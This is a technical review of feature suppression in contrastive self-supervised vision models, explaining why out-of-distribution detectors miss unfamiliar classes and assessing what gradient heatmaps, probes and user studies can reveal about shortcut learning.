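Colour has a similar effect in ordinary photographs. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) removed colour distortion from SimCLR's training alterations, and SimCLR's probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 45.7%. This fits the earlier conjecture that colour becomes a shortcut when training doesn't distort it.

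### When one feature suppresses another

These are examples of feature suppression, in which an image has several features that could identify it and the encoder learns only some of them. In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li put two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and used linear probes to test how well it had learned each size.

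| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, accuracy on the small digit | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Supervised, accuracy on the small digit | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

An untrained network reached 16.5%, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit when the other digit was 80 pixels wide. Lowering the temperature raised the last SimCLR figure only to 39.9%. A heatmap might help diagnose this failure, because the two digits are usually in different places.

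A heatmap would be much less useful when the competing features share the same pixels. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that each combine one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. The encoders with lower training loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature favoured shape and texture at the expense of colour. A heatmap could highlight the coloured shape whichever of these features the encoder had learned.

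Robinson and colleagues also proved that an encoder can suppress a feature even when its loss is as low as possible. By their definition, an encoder f suppresses feature j if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value:

$$P(f(x)\mid z_j=a)=P(f(x)\mid z_j=b)\quad\text{for all } a,b$$

This is strict label blindness, with the feature as the label. The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the number of other images in the comparison grows without limit. The loss then depends only on how well the embeddings of an image's two copies match and how evenly all the embeddings are spread, and one feature can be enough to optimize both. Some encoders that suppress a given feature therefore reach the same minimum loss as others that separate its values completely, so a low training loss is not evidence that an encoder learned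 any particular feature.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tested suppression with handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. When the two images in a training pair shared only the digit, a linear probe misidentified 16.8% of digits. When the images also shared the background, the error rose to 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues then compared several training methods on the same kind of images. Their own method, PrCL, combines contrastive training with filling in hidden patches of the image.

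| Training | Digit accuracy | Background accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| PrCL | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

PrCL encoded both features with the same encoder architecture, so SimCLR's failure to do so came from its training rather than the architecture. A larger embedding of 1,024 dimensions didn't help SimCLR, whose digit accuracy was 15.8%.

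Li and colleagues suggest that training gets stuck at solutions that use only a few of an encoder's many dimensions. If an embedding is optimal for a small number of dimensions, adding coordinates that are always zero leaves every similarity and the loss unchanged, and the gradient remains zero, so training can stop there. But their proof doesn't rule out that this point is a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some directions, so training may be able to escape.

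Their results on FairFace, a set of face photographs, are closer to the problem of the missed expressions:

| Training | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.9% | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| PrCL | 50.0% | 87.2% | 61.2% |
| Labels for ethnicity only | 42.1% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Labels for the attribute tested | 55.5% | 92.5% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that ethnicity suppresses the other two attributes, age and gender. The third row supports this conclusion, since SimCLR did barely better on those two than a network trained only to recognise ethnicity. However, SimCLR also scored 7.7 points below the supervised network on ethnicity, so the evidence is weaker than for the digits. All three attributes affect much of the face, so a highlighted cheek or mouth wouldn't show which of them the encoder had learned.

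All these experiments measure what a linear classifier can recover. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines suppression this way but points out that an embedding can contain a feature that no linear readout recovers. SimCLR's 14.9% therefore shows that a linear classifier could recover almost nothing about the digits, but doesn't prove that the embedding had lost all information about them. Retraining the whole network with labels raised the figure to 92.4%, but this also changed the encoder, so the result can't show whether the original embedding contained that information.

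### Four explanations of a failed detector

Suppression is one reason a detector might miss an unfamiliar class. The feature that distinguishes the class may be missing from the embedding. It may be present but diluted in the score, or the network may have removed it at or before the layer the detector uses. The familiar and unfamiliar classes may also overlap in the images themselves.

A self-supervised model is less likely to learn a feature that varies little between images or changes a lot when images are altered during training. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) describes earlier findings that these models learn only features that vary more between images than under the alterations. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues analyse an idealised form of self-supervised training in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) and prove that it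 keeps the features most stable between two altered copies of an image. They also trained encoders on CelebA, which contains face photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A linear readout could recover some attributes almost perfectly but others much less well. Cropping might make expression harder to learn, since one copy may include the mouth and the other may not.

If a later layer removed the feature, the encoder may not need retraining. SimCLR's projection head loses nearly all the information about rotation in the encoder's output, and it could also lose a feature that a detector needs. Keshtmand and colleagues computed their OOD scores from the 128 numbers that the contrastive loss takes as input, whereas SSD uses the output before the projection head. SSD did better on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but the two studies also trained their encoders differently, so the choice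 of layer may not be the reason.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images limits every detector. Suppose 30% of unfamiliar faces look exactly like familiar ones, and a perfect detector recognises the rest. It ranks the faces correctly in every comparison involving the other 70% and in half of those involving the lookalikes, so its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 85%. Better training or a better score could not raise it. In the face experiment of Yang and colleagues, the supervised classifier reached 70.8%, so the images contained enough information for at least that, and overlap alone can't explain why the SimCLR detectors were close to chance.

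Keshtmand and colleagues averaged the probability that three classifiers gave to each CIFAR-10 class when tested on OOD images. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the averages were between 0.8% and 2.9% per class for CIFAR-100 images and below 0.2% for house numbers. Even at 2.9% each, the ten classes would total only 29%, so the classifiers must have had other classes to choose from, presumably the OOD ones. CIFAR-100 images are easier to mistake for CIFAR-10 images than house numbers are, but this confusion depends on the classifiers and may overstate the true overlap.

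### How a score can dilute a perfect feature

Suppose one of an embedding's 2,048 coordinates represents expression. It is −1 or +1, equally often, in ID images and 3 in every OOD image, so a threshold at 2 separates the groups without error. The other 2,047 coordinates are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

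$$s = x_1^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{2048} x_j^2$$

Expression adds 1 to the score of an ID image and 9 to that of an OOD image, a difference of 8. The other coordinates give the score a standard deviation of √(2 × 2,047), or about 64. When the detector compares a random OOD image with a random ID image, the difference between their scores has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 64√2, or about 90.5. The AUROC is therefore

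$$\Phi\left(\frac{8}{90.5}\right) \approx 0.535$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At 53.5%, this detector would be hard to distinguish from the one that scored 55.0% (±4.5) on unfamiliar expressions. With 128 coordinates instead of 2,048, the same feature would give an AUROC of about 64%. To reach 90% with 2,048, the value of the expression coordinate in OOD images would have to be about 10.8 instead of 3.

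This calculation illustrates the effect but does not model that experiment. It leaves out SSD's rescaling of embeddings to length one, and it assumes independent coordinates, which is unlikely to hold for real embeddings. The assumption of equal variance is realistic for this score, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to unit variance, so a direction that contains only noise counts as much as expression. Nearest-neighbour distances can also dilute a feature, because they add up differences over all the coordinates.

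Luthra and colleagues derive a related result for embeddings with r uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance and two equally common classes. They divide the total within-class variance, summed over both classes, by the squared distance between the class averages. This ratio is (r − 1)/2 even if a linear readout recovers the class perfectly. For 2,048 coordinates, the summed variance is more than a thousand times the squared distance. A score that treats all directions alike can therefore rate classes as thoroughly mixed even when they are easy to separate along one direction.

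Class labels can make a score more sensitive to the important direction. Suppose the expression coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, around an average of −1 or +1, and the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average using each class's own covariance. An OOD value of 3 is then 20 standard deviations from the nearer average and adds 400 to the squared distance, compared with about 1 for an ID image. The AUROC rises to almost 100%, although the encoder's training has not changed.

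Keshtmand and colleagues found a pattern like this in real embeddings. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their MoCo encoder had an AUROC of 78.4% with the Mahalanobis score that uses the ID class labels, but only 57.6% with the label-free density estimate. The ID labels add no information about the test image, so the embedding must already have contained the information that the better score used. An ordinary classifier's embeddings gained nothing from using the labels, scoring 88.3% and 87.5%.

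To explain this, Keshtmand and colleagues split the training embeddings into perpendicular directions and measured how evenly the variance was spread among them. A more even spread means that more directions have substantial variance. MoCo had the most even spread on every dataset, probably because telling individual images apart requires many features. They argue that the density estimate treats all these directions as important, so OOD images that share most of their features with ID images look familiar, while class labels show which directions matter.

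Dilution fits these results well, but the comparison changed the scoring formula as well as adding labels, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Labels also didn't always help much. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, they raised MoCo's AUROC only from 56.9% to 61.4%. The remaining errors could come from a missing feature, the layer, overlap, or a score that still used the embedding poorly.

### What each target can distinguish

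Whether a heatmap helps to choose among the four explanations depends on its target.

| Target | Missing or diluted? | Removed at the layer used? | Overlap in the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the embedding, or its dot product with itself | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Similarity to another image, or the training loss | Cannot tell | A hint, if maps computed before and after the projection head differ | Cannot tell |
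| Score of a classifier trained to recognise the feature | Helpful if the classifier works | Helpful if a classifier works at one layer and fails at another | Cannot tell |
| OOD score | Cannot tell by itself | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Targets based on the whole embedding mix all its features together, as in the example of the two encoders. If nothing at the mouth affected any coordinate, the embedding could not be using the mouth, but a normalised map can't establish that no coordinate is affected. Similarity to another image also mixes features, so a match at the mouth may mean that both faces are smiling or that both have a moustache. If maps computed before and after the projection head differ, the head changed what affects the similarity, but the difference doesn't show which feature the head removed.

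A classifier trained on the feature gives the heatmap a more specific target. Most of the evidence comes from the classifier's accuracy, since high accuracy on new images shows that the embedding contains usable information about expression. The heatmap then helps check whether this information comes from the face or the background. If the classifier fails, its heatmap provides little evidence, because the map will still have a bright region after normalisation.

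The OOD score is the right target for a heatmap meant to show which regions made an image look familiar, but the heatmap can't distinguish a feature missing from the embedding from one diluted in the score. In the example with 2,048 coordinates, expression accounts for 9 of an average score of 2,056, or 0.4%, so the heatmap would usually look much the same if the embedding contained no information about expression. If an expression classifier works well and its heatmap is bright at the mouth, but the OOD score's heatmap is weak there, dilution is a reasonable suspicion. A bright mouth in both heatmaps would not rule out dilution, because the score might be responding to skin tone.

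A gradient heatmap can't reveal overlap, whichever target is used to compute it, because it describes how a network responds to one image, and overlap is a property of two sets of images. For example, a vivid heatmap of a surprised face doesn't show whether some frightened faces look exactly the same.

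## Shortcuts that heatmaps revealed and shortcuts they missed

A heatmap is most likely to expose a shortcut that occupies its own part of the image, such as the scenery behind an object or a caption in the corner. Researchers have found several such shortcuts in models trained without labels, and some then changed the images or the model to check that the shortcut had been correctly identified. Others planted a shortcut themselves, so they knew what it was before they made any heatmaps.

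### Distracting backgrounds

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, studied errors made by classifiers built on three contrastive encoders, including MoCo. For each misclassified photograph, they found the three nearest images in the embedding space. They also trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and computed the gradient of its class score with respect to each pixel, rather than using Grad-CAM.

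In "a considerable number" of the errors, the photograph resembled its nearest neighbours mainly in the background. The strongest gradients also lay across the background, whereas those of a supervised network lay on the object. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the image alterations used in training, which treat every pixel alike, so the loss does not train the encoder to locate the object.

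To test this, they changed the training images with a method called DiLo, which cuts out the object and pastes it onto a new background in some of the altered copies. The encoder then has to match copies that share an object but not a background. Some of the outlines used to cut out objects came from a handcrafted method, which assumes, for example, that pixels near the edge of a photograph are usually background. Others came from a network trained on about 10,000 labelled images. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

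| Encoder | Original training | DiLo, handcrafted outlines | DiLo, outlines from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstDisc | 56.5% | 59.3% | 62.9% |
| CMC | 63.4% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| MoCo | 60.6% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 67.9% | 69.2% |

Every encoder improved, although MoCo v2 gained only 0.4 points from the handcrafted outlines. The network's outlines relied on some human labelling, which may explain part of the larger gains in the last column. Zhao and colleagues also compared four ways of making the outlines for MoCo. Methods with a smaller average error on a separate benchmark produced more accurate encoders, as one would expect if isolating the object mattered.

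Other results are harder to reconcile with this diagnosis. When Zhao and colleagues pasted objects onto pictures of textures, accuracy stayed at 60.6%. They suggest that the textures were too unlike ImageNet photographs, but plain grey backgrounds are also unlike them and worked best. Replacing the background in every training image, instead of in a third to a half of them, cut accuracy to 47.6%, so backgrounds evidently help an encoder as well as hinder it.

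A more direct test would be to swap the backgrounds of the test images and count how many predictions change. Zhao and colleagues don't report one, so their experiment shows that varied backgrounds improve training but only indirectly supports the claim about why the original encoders failed. Even after the new training, the encoder made mistakes on similar-looking classes.

### Captions, logos and people

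A Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* traces the name to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended cues in its handler's posture and expression.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in encoders trained without class labels. They used BiLRP, which shows which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. They first examined PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and captions. BiLRP showed that its embeddings of two COVID-19 chest X-rays were similar largely because both images had text-like annotations.

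A classifier built on PubMedCLIP detected COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative scans. The scans came from two collections, one of which supplied all the positives and some of the negatives. The test set had only 25 negatives from that collection, and the classifier wrongly flagged ten of them (40%), but it flagged no negatives from the other collection. The main results don't include a test with the annotations removed, so the link between the annotations and the false alarms is plausible but unproven.

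The evidence is better for ordinary photographs. For a pair of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, another label-free method that matches altered copies of an image, relied on the truck. For photographs of fish, all three relied on the people in the picture. If the maps are right, an encoder that relied on the logo or the people should do worse when that feature no longer indicates the class. To test this, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each encoder for eight classes of truck and sixteen of fish. They then added a logo to every truck image, and separately kept only the fish photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

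| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish | Fish, only photographs with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results match the maps closely. CLIP lost 4.5 points and the other encoders almost nothing. The researchers then removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, and its accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. Adding the feature highlighted by the map lowered accuracy, and removing the model's response to it reversed the loss, which is more support than most heatmap-based diagnoses have.

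The fish results are less clear, because the selected photographs differ in more than the presence of people. The supervised network also lost 2.0 points, so the selected photographs may be harder. CLIP lost only 2.7 points, although BiLRP had shown that it relied on faces. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, and harder photographs are a less plausible explanation for a drop that large.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training methods than to the data. Cropping, for instance, may favour people in the centre of the picture because they remain recognisable in most crops. This explanation is reasonable for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The contrast with CLIP is weaker evidence for it, because CLIP differed in both its training method and its data, which were captioned images from the internet.

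### An anomaly detector that relied on fine detail

The same preprint examines D2Neighbors, a model much closer to an OOD detector. It looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with defect-free ones. Its score is a softened minimum of the squared distances to the training images, so it resembles a nearest-neighbour OOD detector that uses pixels instead of embeddings. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.92 across five kinds of product.

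A pixel heatmap placed much of the score on the actual defects, but a noticeable share fell on the background. The heatmap could not show why. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore divided the score by level of detail as well as by position. They used the patterns v_k of the discrete cosine transform, which range from smooth shading to fine stripes and checks. These patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so the squared distance between an image x and a training image u splits exactly among them:

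$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big((x-u)\cdot v_k\big)^2$$

This showed that the background's share came mostly from the finest patterns. Such fine detail isn't tied to one location, so a map of positions alone shows it only as a faint haze.

The researchers checked the diagnosis by changing the program that shrinks the photographs before the detector compares them. The new program smooths away the finest detail. The images looked better, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. When the researchers added a blur at the detector's input, F1 was 0.94 with the old program and 0.93 with the new one.

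As the diagnosis also predicts, the new shrinking program did less harm when the distance formula gave less weight to small differences. Suppose 10,000 background pixels each differ from the training image by 0.01, and ten pixels on a defect each differ by 1. Adding up the plain differences gives 100 for the background and 10 for the defect. Adding up their squares gives 1 and 10, and with fourth powers the background's total is almost zero. In the experiment, the program lowered F1 by 0.19 with plain differences, 0.12 with squares and 0.08 with fourth powers.

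Part of the drop in performance may come from the threshold. The smoother images lowered the scores of every photograph, so a threshold set on the old images would miss defects even if the detector still ranked the photographs well. Comparing AUROC before and after the change would show whether the ranking also got worse, but the main results include only F1 and the rate of missed defects. Either way, a user who kept the old threshold would have missed about a quarter of the defects.

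In an earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues from the same group found such effects in several types of anomaly detector. They blamed the structure of the detectors, which kept them from using the relevant features however much data was available. They proposed combining different detectors so that their weaknesses cancel out.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

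In all these cases, researchers made the maps first and learned afterwards whether the maps were right. When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they can check that the network learned it before they make the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a training set in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The trained network was 97% accurate at classifying backgrounds that contained no animals, so it had learned the shortcut.

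They then tested 15 heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM, by comparing each map with two versions of a correct one. The first version marked the whole background evenly. Most methods had a similarity (SSIM) to it between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored below 0.08. The second version weighted the background by the map that the same method gave for the background alone. Against this version, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do identify the background. That conclusion is fair, but the ranking of the methods depended on which map counted as correct.

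Methods can also disagree about the same planted shortcut. In an example from *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), Integrated Gradients highlighted both an aeroplane and the blue sky behind it, while a variant of the method highlighted the sky. Someone who didn't already suspect the sky could reasonably see nothing wrong with the first map.

The 2020 study also tested faults that leave no visible trace in the image. When 10% of the training images had the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). In some settings, a network's maps of OOD images also looked like those from a network trained on that kind of image. A normal-looking map is therefore poor evidence that an image resembles the network's training data.

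### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A user who knows about a shortcut can choose images that contain it and check whether the map highlights it. More often, users face the harder problem of discovering a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to compare these situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

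They first checked that each network used the shortcut or ignored it, as intended. They took images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share it now assigned to that class. A network counted as using the shortcut if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for all three signals. They then compared heatmaps using SSIM. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the patient's stage of bone growth.

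| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, network that uses the tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, normal network, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged X-ray, one network compared with the other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

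In the first row, the easy case, all four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. The second row shows false alarms. The normal network ignored the tag, but its maps resembled a map of the tag nearly as much as those of the network that relied on it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps matched the tag even better (0.76) than the other network's (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from blank areas that the maps share. But a user who sees a bright tag could also easily mistake a normal network for one that relies on the tag.

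The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this user. The results for guided backpropagation support this conclusion, because its maps of the two networks were nearly alike. This method had also done badly when researchers replaced trained weights with random ones. For the other three methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak by the study's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ.

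I think the conclusion still holds, because an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. The user also has only one network, so they can't compare its heatmaps with those of a normal copy. The SSIM figures don't capture these limits.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. All four methods did poorly at indicating it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A heatmap can highlight the blurred background without showing that the model relies on the blur.

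*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts after all, and offers a way to compare very different kinds of method on this task. Such a score can show that explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but only a study of people can show whether they would notice it.

### A white marker in the corner

One recent experiment suggests that a heatmap of a clean image can reveal a shortcut. It appears in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook whose preface credits an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, with most of the writing. Two small networks learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 CIFAR-10 images of each. For the second network, every automobile image in the training set had a white 5×5-pixel square in its top-left corner.

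The ordinary network was 86.5% accurate on clean test images and 83.5% on marked ones. The network trained with the marker was 98.0% accurate on marked images but 63.0% on clean ones, so it relied on the marker. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the 25 pixels of the marker's position.

| Network | Test images | Input gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
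| Ordinary | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

For the marked images, the heatmaps again revealed a known shortcut. The last row is stranger, because the corner of a clean image contains only background. If the brightest points were scattered evenly, about 2.4% of them would land there.

Since the network can't have found a marker in that corner, a peak there probably means that the score still depends on the pixels where a marker would be. A small change to those pixels would alter the score more than a change elsewhere, and the absence of a marker may itself count as evidence for "cat". This reading fits input gradients, which measure how much the score responds to such changes.

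Grad-CAM needs a further explanation. It multiplies its channel weights by activations, so some channel must be active in the empty corner. This may be because convolutional layers usually surround an image with zeros, which makes a corner look different from the middle. A channel that learned to detect a white square in the corner may therefore respond partly to the corner itself. Birchfield doesn't test this.

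Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two methods when the marker is absent. But the 92% is not an accuracy rate, because nobody knows how many clean images should have their peak in the corner. If the corner channel is active in every image, Grad-CAM will highlight the corner whether or not it affected that particular prediction. Someone looking at the heatmap for a single clean image would see a bright patch on road or sky and might well attribute the prediction to what is there.

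Counting where the heatmaps peak is more useful than examining any one map, because even someone who had never heard of the marker would become suspicious on finding that most peaked in the same corner. This works only because the marker was always in the same place, and a hospital tag whose position varied would not produce such a pattern.

This demonstration is small, with two classes, one marker and a single network of each kind. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, the ordinary network on clean images. That network's score of 0% on marked images suggests that it did not tend to highlight the corner, but repeating the test with several networks would be more convincing.

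### What people do with heatmaps

Even a heatmap that highlights a shortcut helps only if people interpret it correctly. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs along with a classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

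| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Most participants who saw the network with the background shortcut said that the map didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A shortcut is dangerous when the predictions look right, and then people have only the map to judge the network by.

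The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only one of two groups was told that the network might rely on a misleading signal. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, while others saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV, which measures how much a named concept such as "stripes" affects a class, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median rating for the network that relied on a shortcut.

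| Explanation | Not told of possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that no uninformed group clearly rejected the network. The heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference in the uninformed group. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and warning people about shortcuts didn't lower it further. Only TCAV, whose output explicitly names the suspected concept, led informed participants to reject the network.

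Adebayo and colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. In a large study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), heatmaps of photographs were no more effective than showing people the nearest training images, which a nearest-neighbour detector finds anyway. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images.

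Surveys of how people feel about a heatmap don't measure whether it reveals a shortcut. Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students, each with at least a year's experience in computer vision, rate 60 gradient maps made from 20 images and three kinds of network. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table lists the average ratings for each network and its accuracy on ordinary test images.

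| Training | Enough information (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The students trusted the most accurate network least. That may have been reasonable, because the other two networks resisted deliberate attacks far better and the students never saw the accuracy figures. None of the survey questions had a right answer, so the survey can't show whether a tidier map helps people catch errors. 58% of the students chose the smoothed map as the most comprehensible, often because it matched the object better. But a map could also match the object when the network relied on a shortcut located there.

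### Choosing which maps to show

Most diagnoses in research papers rest on a few printed heatmaps, which researchers usually choose after they know the model failed. This makes a false explanation easy to illustrate. Suppose a detector misses many unfamiliar facial expressions, and 30% of all its heatmaps are weak around the mouth for reasons unrelated to the failure. A researcher who suspects that the encoder ignores the mouth looks through 20 heatmaps of missed faces for four that are weak there. The chance of finding at least four is 89%. If the researcher had picked four faces at random before making the heatmaps, the chance that all four would be weak around the mouth would be under 1%.

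The researcher in this example may be honest, since choosing the clearest picture for a figure is normal practice and a map that doesn't fit the story can look noisy. Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a map. A bright cheek suggests that the encoder didn't use the mouth if the detector missed the face, but that it used signs of the smile in the cheek if the detector detected the face. Trying several layers, targets or methods for each image gives the researcher more chances to find a map that fits the story.

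Heatmaps of failures also need to be compared with heatmaps of successes. Finding that 60% of missed faces have maps that are weak at the mouth wouldn't explain the misses if the figure were also 60% for the faces that the detector caught. Zhao and colleagues examined errors but didn't count how many fitted their account, or say how often the encoders highlighted the background when the prediction was right. Their comparison with a supervised network and the retraining experiment give their account some support. The heatmap of a face from Yang and colleagues has neither kind of support.

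The BiLRP examples also appear to be hand-picked, but this matters less for the garbage trucks. The maps raised a suspicion about logos, which the researchers then tested on the whole test set, so the choice of examples could not affect the result.

To use the heatmaps themselves as evidence, researchers can choose images at random, include successes as well as failures, and define a weak response at the mouth numerically in advance. Someone who doesn't know which faces the detector missed can then try to separate the maps of missed faces from the rest. If they can't, the heatmaps don't explain the failure, even if a few look persuasive.

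## Tests that can confirm or refute a diagnosis

The heatmap from Yang and colleagues shows little gradient around the mouth, which may suggest that the encoder never learned facial expressions. If so, the embedding should also fail several tests that need no heatmap. Three rival explanations each predict a different pattern of results: the score dilutes the expression feature, the network removes that feature before the layer the detector uses, or familiar and unfamiliar faces look too much alike.

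### Reading expression from a frozen encoder

The most direct test of the claim is to train a linear probe to classify expression from the frozen embeddings, then measure its accuracy on new people. If the training and test sets shared people, the probe could succeed by matching nearly identical photographs. The labels should include the expressions held out from the detector, because those are the ones the detector missed.

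A linear probe's accuracy on its own training images means little, because with 2,048 coordinates and a constant, the probe can fit almost any division of 2,049 images into two groups.

Accuracy above chance on new images isn't enough either, because random filters also respond to edges and shapes. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that networks with random weights averaged 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in their fifth convolutional layer. The main control is therefore the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder. If the trained encoder does no better, its training added no expression information that a linear classifier can use. Guessing among seven expressions gives 14.3% accuracy, but one class in the dataset that Yang and colleagues used is badly out of balance with the others, so averaging the per-expression accuracies is fairer.

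Yang and colleagues chose their encoder using a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy probably measured how well the embedding separated the familiar expressions. They may therefore already have most of an answer, but they don't report that accuracy.

### What probes of other face encoders found

Two other groups have tested SimCLR encoders trained on faces. Shu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Facial Expression Recognition*, trained a ResNet-50 on videos of 1,251 celebrities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pose-disentangled Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Facial Representation*, trained a 16-layer network on a larger collection of celebrity videos. The dataset in the study of the failed detector is also called FER-2013.

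| Study | Test set | Encoder and readout | SimCLR accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FER-2013 | frozen, linear | 49.5% | 14.3% |
| Shu and colleagues | AffectNet | frozen, three layers | 53.5% | 12.5% |
| Shu and colleagues | FER-2013 | retrained with labels | 68.5% | 14.3% |

The last row is the easiest to misuse because it has the highest accuracy and the right dataset. However, its encoder was not frozen, so the network could learn expressions from the labels during retraining. A network that started from ordinary ImageNet training reached 69.1% after the same retraining.

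The AffectNet result does come from a frozen encoder, and its accuracy is more than four times chance. This accuracy requires at least 0.7 of a possible 3 bits of information about expression, by the same Fano calculation as for Moon and Park's encoder. But Shu and colleagues describe a three-layer readout, although their table calls it linear evaluation. This readout can combine coordinates in ways a linear probe can't, so the result doesn't show that expression lies along a simple direction.

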